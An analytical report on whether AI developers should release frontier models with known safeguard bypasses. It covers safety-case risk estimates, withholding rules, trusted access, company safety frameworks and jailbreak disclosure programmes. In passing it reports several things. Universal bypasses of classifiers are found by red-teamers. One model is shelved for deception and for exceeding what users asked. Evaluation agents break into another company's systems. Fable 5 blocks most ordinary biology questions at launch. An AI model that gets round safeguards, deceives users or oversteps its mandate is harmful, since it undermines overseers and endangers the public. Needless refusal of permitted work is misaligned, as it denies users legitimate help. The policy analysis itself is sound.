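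Fable 5's safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August it retrained the classifier and reported that biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent in its tests, so by its own later standard most of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic defends the launch by saying that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

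A developer can block biology requests and still serve accountants, which is a serious argument against withholding a whole model because one area is not ready. This approach works less well for software, where harmless and harmful requests can belong to the same task and a large share of customers want help with code.

### From red-team results to a risk estimate

A wide margin and a long red-team exercise do not establish how much harm to expect. Supporters of release look for that answer in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a UK Ministry of Defence standard, defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In one kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help with serious harm. Anthropic cannot argue this for Fable 5, because it says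 that models of this class would substantially help attackers if they had no safeguards. It has to show that the safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and explains why this is sufficient. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence and to criticise the final justification. Stating the requirements first makes sense because a developer that writes them after seeing the results can choose ones it has already met. At launch, Anthropic named the areas its classifiers covered, but it published the detailed list of what they should and should not block in a post after the model's return, when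 people were already arguing about where the boundary lay.

*An Example Safety Case*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, turns evidence from safeguard tests into a number. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a way to connect test results to release decisions. The paper's imaginary developer is worried about novices who would spend more than two weeks on an attack, and defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red-teamers try to get the answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long they take and how useful each answer is compared with what the unprotected model would give. If a red-teamer does something that would get a real user banned, the developer adds time to the score.

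The exercise produces an estimate of delay. Suppose an attack takes 80 answers and a novice can work through four a day, so that it would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting past the safeguards adds 100 days, the novice needs 120. If half of all would-be attackers would work for 20 days but only one in fifty would work for 120, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by 96 percent. (The figures are invented.)

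In the paper's notation, an attacker who needs *r* answers and handles *Q* a day takes *r*/*Q* days with the unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

The expected yearly harm is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how the time attackers are willing to spend varies. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and without the model, and the difference is the uplift. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set beforehand.

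The calculation is reliable only if the claims that support it are true. The developer has to show that its model adds no serious risk by any other route, that the test requests resemble real ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The red-teamers must be more capable than the attackers they represent, earn large rewards for success, and have no competing incentive such as shares in the company. The developer must also keep the safeguards in place. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, it must act within a month, restricting access if necessary.

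Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions behind the formula and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. They assume that attackers succeed only after at least two weeks of work, that attempts arrive evenly through the year and are independent of each other, and that the model affects risk only by saving time. They also assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and gain nothing by making more requests each day.

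These assumptions suit a slow project, such as making a biological weapon, much better than they suit hacking, where one answer that reveals a serious flaw might lead to an attack the same day. The paper acknowledges that its argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, and leaves fast-moving threats to future work. It also models only novices, while Anthropic's biology post is concerned with well-resourced attackers, including states with weapons programmes. The most developed version of the supporters' method is therefore weakest on cyberattacks, the risk that led the government to act against Fable 5.

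### A worked example

A simpler calculation, using invented figures, shows where such an estimate is fragile. Suppose 10,000 people a year try to use a model for a damaging cyberattack, and 5 percent persist after the first few blocks. Each of those 500 has a 1 percent chance of success before a ban, as in the earlier arithmetic, so five succeed. If each success does $2 million of harm, the expected total is $10 million a year. If the same people would have succeeded twice with other tools, the model adds three successes, or $6 million of harm.

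The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the total before subtracting what other tools would have done.

| Assumption | Starting figure | Range tried | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 10,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 | $5 million to $20 million |
| Share who persist | 5% | 2% to 10% | $4 million to $20 million |
| Chance of success before a ban | 1% | 0.2% to 50% | $2 million to $500 million |
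| Harm per success | $2 million | $0.5 million to $20 million | $2.5 million to $100 million |

The expected harm is the product of the four figures, so doubling any of them doubles it. The chance of success matters most because it can be wrong by the largest factor and can change suddenly. The 1 percent figure depends on the assumption that the three layers make unrelated mistakes. If they all miss the same tenth of harmful requests, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, and a persistent attacker is slightly more likely to succeed than to be banned. A published universal bypass would have a similar effect and would also lead more people to persist. If half of the 10,000 did so, the expected harm would be $5 billion.

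Those totals are for a failure that lasts all year. If the developer fixed it within a month, the expected harm in the $500 million case would fall to about $51 million. A fix within a day would reduce it to about $11 million. This is the best argument for funding monitoring and quick repair as well as stronger classifiers.

Harm per success is the next largest source of error, and averages can hide it. Suppose one success in a thousand did $10 billion of damage and the rest did $2 million each. The average would rise to about $12 million and the yearly total to about $60 million. But with five successes a year, the chance of the $10 billion disaster would be only 0.5 percent in any year. A developer could operate for a decade without one and learn very little about whether its estimate was right.

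### When layers fail together

Critics can fairly object that real layers share weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers and refusals were all trained on examples, so a disguised request unlike any of those examples might get past both. A request that the classifiers miss may also go unflagged, which would make a ban less likely in the same cases where the bypass is more likely to succeed.

Supporters reply that a developer should never trust an overall miss rate calculated by multiplying the miss rates of separate layers. It should have red-teamers attack the whole system, which directly exposes weaknesses the layers share. It can also add layers that don't depend on reading a request correctly, such as identity checks and reports from outside researchers. For example, Anthropic learned of the Amazon finding from Amazon, regardless of whether its own classifiers had flagged anything.

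Clymer and colleagues also simulate a deployment in which a universal bypass suddenly makes every safeguard useless, and record how quickly successful attacks increase. With their example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. It takes that long because the simulation assumes that attackers need a long time to complete an attack. If a model could help someone break into a hospital's network in an afternoon, the developer in the same simulation would have very little time to respond, and this argument for release would be much weaker.

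### What defenders of software gain

Supporters weigh this risk against the benefits, especially for people who protect software. Software has flaws whether or not anyone releases an AI model, and each flaw that defenders find and repair first leaves attackers with one fewer to use. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security researchers that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. It admits that attackers can also build exploits from public reports and patches, so the benefit depends on how quickly people install the patches.

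Automated tools such as fuzzers, which test software with large numbers of unusual inputs, are a precedent for release. They have long found flaws at a scale that people cannot match, and anyone can download them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that fuzzers became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The precedent may not hold for everything a Mythos-level model can do, because such a model, unlike a fuzzer, can plan and carry out several stages of an attack.

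Moussouris also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, which added rules on "intrusion software" in 2013. The rules were worded so broadly that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and she and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions. She expected controls on Fable 5 to hurt defenders in the same way while doing nothing to stop attackers. Many of her colleagues agreed. By 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed Stamos's letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told the outlet that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research".

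The argument supports Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately withhold much of what a security team would want. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Security staff can still use it to repair known flaws, debug code and analyse logs, but supporters cannot credit it with the full defensive value of the underlying model while counting only the risk that remains behind its safeguards. A wider safety margin lowers both benefit and risk, so a fair comparison has to measure them at the same setting.

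### Who chooses the benefit

A developer that weighs risk against benefit also decides which benefits to count, and it has a financial interest in that choice. The research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* remarked that a company about to sell shares to the public was never going to hold back its best model indefinitely. Anthropic's launch announcement included praise from customers such as Stripe, which reported that Fable 5 had finished a software migration in a day that would have taken a team more than two months. That benefit is real, but it goes to Stripe and Anthropic, while the victims of a successful attack may get nothing from the model.

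The choice of baseline is at least as open to abuse. Anthropic measures uplift against tools that are already available, and illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. On its draft scale, a bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have been serious. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This baseline is sensible for judging a single bypass, but if every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest releases, each can truthfully report that its model adds little, while together they make attackers much more capable.

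Supporters can reasonably argue that a model's benefits matter, even though a safety case does not strictly take them into account. A safety case tests whether the risk is below a threshold, and a model that fails stays unreleased however useful or profitable it is. But somebody has to set that threshold, and people usually tolerate more risk from something they value. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch, which annoyed paying customers. A company that considered only its revenue would have been slow to do that. But the same blocks also let Anthropic start selling the model in June.

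The UK institute's guidance offers a partial remedy. If a developer states its requirements before testing, shows its reasoning to outside reviewers and publishes a redacted version of that reasoning, others can see when it has picked a convenient benefit or baseline. The developer still decides whether to release the model, but it has to defend that decision to people who do not share its interests.

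### Resilience and the developer's share of the duty

Some researchers think the debate puts too much weight on the model's safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one part. They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm from any source, "the most neglected component today". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already noted that many existing approaches concentrate on how developers build and release capabilities, and proposed ways for society to adapt to those capabilities.

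In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, got better at patching and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan call for similar work now in schools, hospitals and power grids, and for better screening of synthetic biology orders.

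In the safety-case formula, resilience reduces the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds, whatever tool the attacker uses. Its advantage over safeguards is that it works just as well after someone has bypassed the classifiers. In the worked example, if better backups halved the harm per successful attack, they would halve both the $10 million estimate and the $500 million one.

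On this view, a bypass alone does not show that the developer failed in its duty. Software vendors, hospitals and governments share the task of limiting the damage, and a developer that released its model into a well-defended society could reasonably accept more residual risk. But Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience underwhelming, and they expect a rough transition. A developer whose safety case relied on unfunded defences would be counting on protection that does not exist, so for now the neglect of resilience is a reason for stronger safeguards or a later release.

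Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. A hospital administrator might object to paying for protection against a danger created by another company's product. Developers can cover part of that cost, as Anthropic has done through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Kapoor and Narayanan thought Glasswing was important but insufficient on its own, because many of the institutions most at risk, such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies, lack the capacity to defend themselves.

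## The case for holding a model back until known bypasses are closed

People who want developers to hold back models with known bypasses argue that weighing risk against benefit fails when one successful misuse could cause mass harm, when the people exposed never agreed to the risk, and when the company doing the weighing is competing to release first. A small hospital that cannot defend itself, for example, has no say in whether a developer releases a model that could help someone attack it. A developer that knows of a bypass and releases the model anyway has chosen a risk for others that it could have avoided by waiting.

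### Why an average can mislead

In an expected-harm calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths. After an accident that kills ten people, a country can treat the injured, compensate the families and change its rules. An attack that killed 10,000 could overwhelm the country's hospitals, and probably no developer could pay for the damage.

Monitoring and quick repair, which supporters of release rely on to limit the harm from a bypass, reduce the number of attacks that follow a first success but cannot undo the first one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, focuses on this kind of case. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks a capability only if the harm would be immediate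 or nobody could feasibly remedy it. If a single attack could do that much damage, fixing the bypass the next day would be too late.

Separate estimates also hide how risk accumulates across an industry, because no single developer's safety case would include the total. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance each year of enabling a disaster, as in the earlier worked example. Its developer might reasonably call that low. But if ten such models stayed on sale for ten years and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the models would partly serve the same attackers and society would improve its defences after near misses.

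Supporters of release can answer that a safety case may limit the chance of a catastrophe as well as average harm. That is correct, so the remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can estimate such a small chance well enough to rely on it. People who would hold the model back doubt that anyone can, and prefer a rule based on something testers can observe, such as whether somebody has a working bypass.

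### A risk chosen for other people

The hospitals and banks that attackers target have not accepted the developer's terms, as its customers have. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out cars and electricity as well as AI, so the argument is more convincing when it is about who benefits and who sets the level of risk. Most pedestrians also travel by car, and public authorities set the speed limits. By contrast, a company that releases a frontier model collects the revenue and also decides how much risk other people should bear.

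Competition makes that decision less trustworthy. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it prioritized releasing the model safely "as soon as we could", even with overly broad safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Developers who estimate risk honestly can also release a dangerous model. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several parties can act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. A developer can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence of safety than its own estimate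 seems to require, but this is hard when a rival is about to launch.

A developer that knows about a specific bypass has more responsibility for it. If two models have the same flaw but only one developer has found and reproduced it, only that developer could have delayed release until the flaw was fixed. It also knows something that potential victims do not, and it usually has to keep the details from them.

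*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made a similar point about Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged the model too great a cyber risk for the public without safeguards. The newsletter argued that if users could easily bypass those safeguards, the danger was foreseeable, and large enough that it could prompt governments to intervene if another technology posed it. The newsletter did not establish that bypassing them was easy, and professional testers at Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt their attack to the launch configuration. The argument is also much weaker when a developer has admitted only in general terms that bypasses must exist.

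### Three rules for holding back

People who favour withholding have at least three different rules in mind:

- A zero-bypass rule forbids release while any bypass is possible.
- A universal-bypass rule forbids release while the developer knows of a working universal bypass.
- A withdrawal rule allows release, but the developer must take the model down after a credible report of a bypass and keep it down until it has tested a fix.

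According to press accounts of the June talks, unnamed officials wanted guardrails that nobody could defeat, which matches the zero-bypass rule. David Sacks, speaking on the record, asked for something closer to the withdrawal rule. Fortune (2026), which spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, describes the same choice between repair and withdrawal. Nolan reports, citing Politico, that Scott Bessent told Dario Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and was "overly confident".

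The universal-bypass rule has less explicit support. The Center for AI Safety's argument points towards it, since the argument depends on how easily users can get past the safeguards, not on whether anyone ever could, but the newsletter did not propose a rule. Similarly, OpenAI's framework requires the company to show, for a model with dangerous capabilities, that it has sufficiently addressed "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. A working universal bypass would surely be one of those, but the framework lets OpenAI address it by monitoring or vetting users, so the company would not always have to close the bypass.

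The three rules would have led to different outcomes for Fable 5. A zero-bypass rule would have kept it off the market on 9 June. A universal-bypass rule would probably have allowed the launch if "universal" meant a method that worked through long harmful tasks, because no tester had completed one. Under the broader definition in Ben Hayum's paper for CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute's single-question bypass might have stopped it. A withdrawal rule would have allowed the launch but required Anthropic to withdraw the model when Amazon reported its finding, if that report met the credibility standard.

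### What developers have already held back

Developers have held models back several times in 2026, which suggests that competition does not make it impossible. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations and said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". One reason for caution was how quickly Mythos could write exploits. According to Axios, it needed 31 minutes to write one for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after announcing the restriction.

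OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for a similar reason. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

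The company also had reason to slow down because AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

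Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled a launch altogether. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

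This decision is an imperfect precedent for holding a model back over known bypasses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, which it could test for internally. Bypasses depend on what attackers invent later, so a developer that waits for its safeguards to pass may not know when to stop waiting. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up less by cancelling than it would have by withholding its first model at that level. Even so, a large developer facing strong competition cancelled a model within weeks of its planned launch because the model had failed an internal standard.

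### Trusted access as a middle course

Developers can restrict who gets a model's more dangerous abilities instead of withholding the model from everyone. Under trusted access, they give those abilities to people whose identity and purpose they have checked, while everyone else gets a guarded version or an older model. This helps where a classifier cannot distinguish a hired security tester's requests from a criminal's.

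OpenAI's framework lists measures that could support such a programme. The developer can verify identities, write usage rules for particular customers, limit how quickly they can send requests, and test whether a banned user can open new accounts at scale. It can then widen access in stages and look for abuse at each stage.

Anthropic varies access by field as well as by user. In addition to the Mythos 5 programme for cyber defenders, it planned one that would give selected biologists the model without its biology safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, until it can better limit access to "known good actors".

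OpenAI likewise limited Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer. But according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), paying ChatGPT customers were due to get the guarded model only days after its limited release. That schedule left little time to learn from the first users.

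Vetting can also fail. US officials suspected that a South Korean firm with Mythos access had ties to China. Every additional partner also has employees who could misuse an account or lose control of one. The Center for AI Safety reported in June that Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. A programme of that size protects more software but is harder to supervise than one with 12 partners.

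With trusted access, a developer can withhold a model from the public without denying it to defenders who qualify. But this addresses the concerns behind withholding only if the public version stays unavailable or its safeguards are good enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a universal bypass of the public version could give an unvetted user much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners.

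### Safety frameworks as promises

Several developers have published safety frameworks that state which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before releasing a model that has them. Outsiders can then compare a company's conduct with its commitments. Some of these commitments also have legal consequences. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

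The April 2025 version of that framework has two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards during development too.

To decide what is sufficient, staff first identify the plausible ways severe harm could happen. They match each one to safeguards, choose how to measure those safeguards, and set the level the safeguards must reach. A Safeguards Report records the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can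 reverse it.

For misuse, OpenAI's framework lets the company rely on one or more of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them before the harm becomes unacceptable, and that the people with access will not misuse the model. A known bypass therefore does not automatically break OpenAI's promise, and the framework suggests measuring how long the company takes to patch "a new known jailbreak". If OpenAI finds evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether its protection is sufficient, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

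Critics think such wording commits the company to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard for High models "super vague", since sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the same revision brought stronger requirements for what sufficiently minimising risk means in practice. The process is more detailed than that phrase, but the published text gives no number for acceptable risk. The suggested tests are illustrative, and OpenAI reserves the right to use others.

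In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, a method it called flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately. That was probably an improvement, because a model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer disguised ones.

A more controversial change allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's promise still depends partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

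Astra tested the framework at its highest level. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered the original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

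OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller runs under stricter controls. A defender could say that the promise worked, because it made the company slow down at great expense. A critic could reply that OpenAI wrote the new standard and declared its own model had met it, all in less than a month. Both descriptions are consistent with what the company published.

Anthropic's promises are also hard to interpret. The company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the biological threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for helping to create novel weapons, though it called the decision close. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model had probably crossed the line that the policy was meant to draw, regardless of the technical definition. In one exercise, two-person teams using the model finished in 16 hours what expert graders estimated would otherwise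 take an average of 72.5 working days.

Anthropic's April condition for a wider release, safeguards that "reliably prevent misuse", can also be read in two ways. If "reliably" means almost always, the company could truthfully say in June that it had met the condition and that completely preventing universal bypasses was likely impossible. But if readers took it to mean that the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, the two statements conflict.

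A developer could make its promise easier to check by naming the layer meant to stop the harm from each known bypass and giving evidence that it does. For example, Anthropic reported that Trajectory Labs had obtained a Firefox exploit, but readers could not tell whether Anthropic expected monitoring to catch an attacker using the same strategy. The scope of the promise also matters. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of casualties, so the company could keep its promise about severe harm even if a bypass helped a criminal extort one hospital. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, but the framework does not set the standard for those measures.

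### What the rules would stop

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Anthropic's objection that the government's standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is correct about a rule that allows no bypasses, and it would also be correct about a rule that requires withdrawing a model over any bypass, since Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones.

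Officials partly answered this by saying that their concern began at the level of Mythos. A rule limited to such models would leave weaker ones on sale. In defending Fable 5, which handed some requests to Opus 4.8, Mowshowitz argued that the realistic alternative was to use Opus 4.8 for everything. Opus 4.8 was capable, but he found Fable 5 a "step change" better. Holding back such a model would deprive users of that improvement for as long as the delay lasted, and under a zero-bypass rule the delay might never end.

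The universal-bypass rule avoids that result, but it gives developers a reason not to look for bypasses. A company that tests for an afternoon is less likely to know of a universal bypass than one that pays for 1,000 hours of attacks. The rule would need to require a minimum amount of testing by people with an incentive to find one.

A withdrawal rule affects people who already depend on the model. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argued that the June order in effect signaled to the world that it should not build its future on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government. If any reported bypass triggered withdrawal, a company could also interrupt a competitor's business by finding and reporting a trivial one.

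Supporters can answer much of this criticism by requiring evidence of serious uplift before a model is withdrawn, and by allowing partial withdrawals. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all security-related coding to Opus 4.8 until its new classifier was ready, much as it did with biology at launch. That would have disrupted many programmers' work, but accountants and lawyers could have kept using the model. Supporters also have to define what counts as a tested fix. Anthropic's new classifier still occasionally missed the reported technique. The government accepted this in June, but a rule requiring complete closure would not allow it.

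### Delay and less careful rivals

A developer that waits may lose customers to a less careful one. Anthropic has used this argument. According to the Center for AI Safety, the company wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but indicated that it would not pause alone because that would let the "least cautious" developers catch up. In August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

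The events of 2026 suggest that a short delay does less harm than this argument implies. OpenAI held up parts of Astra's development for several weeks and still launched what it called a state-of-the-art model in September. Restricting Mythos Preview also seems to have kept its abilities scarce for a while. In mid-June, about two months after the restriction began, an administration official still thought no other model on the market had passed the bar Mythos set. By September, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. If the two models are roughly comparable, Anthropic's lead was about five months. That is long enough for organised defenders to repair many flaws, but too short for withholding to be a permanent solution.

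A dangerous release can also do further harm even when a rival has already released a model carelessly. Attackers may choose whichever model is easiest to bypass, but a more capable model can let them do things that the rival's cannot. The competition argument is strongest when an equally capable rival model is already available, because waiting then deprives honest users of the new model and barely slows attackers. Open-weight models make that situation more likely over time.

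The remaining answer is for developers to wait together. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, and will work with other developers on voluntary standards in the meantime. A shared rule would spread the burden of delay among developers and remove much of the advantage of releasing first. Someone would have to decide when a model had triggered the rule, and a competitor could hardly do that fairly.

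## The case for taking the judgement out of the developer's hands

A developer has a reason to play down how serious a bypass is, just as a competitor has a reason to exaggerate it. Some critics therefore object less to releasing a model with known bypasses than to letting the developer judge them. The same company usually receives the report of a bypass, grades it, decides when to fix it and controls what the person who found it may say in public.

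Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) state this view most fully in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research non-profit MATS, has found universal bypasses in several families of models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and would probably get more work if outside testers had a larger role. They say a developer can usually fix a bypass once it knows about it, but many researchers have no safe way to report one, those who do often have to promise permanent silence, and the developer then grades the report by rules it does not publish.

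### Reporting channels and their terms

Paying outsiders to find bypasses is a recent practice. In August 2024, Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Anthropic was about to test one with HackerOne, which runs such "bug bounty" programmes. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Anthropic and OpenAI were still the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses.

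Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal bypass that draws detailed information about biological threats from a model. Researchers must apply, and those accepted get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and a set of harmful questions to try on it. The company decides what counts by its "sole criteria and discretion" and sets the payment with an internal grading rubric. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but may not reveal any bypass without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's bounty has similar terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

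These agreements serve a purpose, since attackers could use a bypass published before the developer repairs it. But a ban that continues after the repair hides how often safeguards fail and how long developers take to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the terms keep researchers from informing governments. They also find it unclear whether a researcher who discovers a method that works on several companies' models may tell more than one of those companies.

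A researcher who refuses to sign an NDA, or whose application the company rejects, can publish the bypass on social media, but criminals will see it there too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that such a researcher has nowhere safe to send a bypass involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal biological bypasses and mentions no application or NDA. However, the page does not promise payment, a reply or a fix.

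Anthropic treats cyber bypasses of Fable 5 more openly. Anyone can report one without an NDA, publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, and the timing supports them, since Anthropic opened this channel after the government had forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber bypass. Anthropic might answer that biological details stay dangerous for longer than a software flaw that people can patch. That would justify more secrecy about prompts and outputs, but not stopping a researcher from telling a government that the bypass exists.

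Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for bypasses because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. When they tried the reporting options inside Google's products, they could mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but could not describe the method that had produced the answer.

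SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes model behaviour from its bounty and provides an email address for safety reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal bypass to that address, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, and one case cannot show how it handles others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to answer such reports.

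The evidence about Meta is conflicting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list it among the companies that exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published a month earlier, credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Both could be right if Meta pays selected testers for such findings but does not accept them from the public.

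| Company | How outsiders can report a bypass | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid bounty and open form for universal biological bypasses; open programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | NDA for the bounty; no NDA and no payment for the cyber programme |
| OpenAI | Paid bounty for weapons-related bypasses | Application and NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal-complaint form in its products | No guarantee of action |
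| Meta | Accounts conflict | Accounts conflict |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety reports | No bounty for model behaviour |

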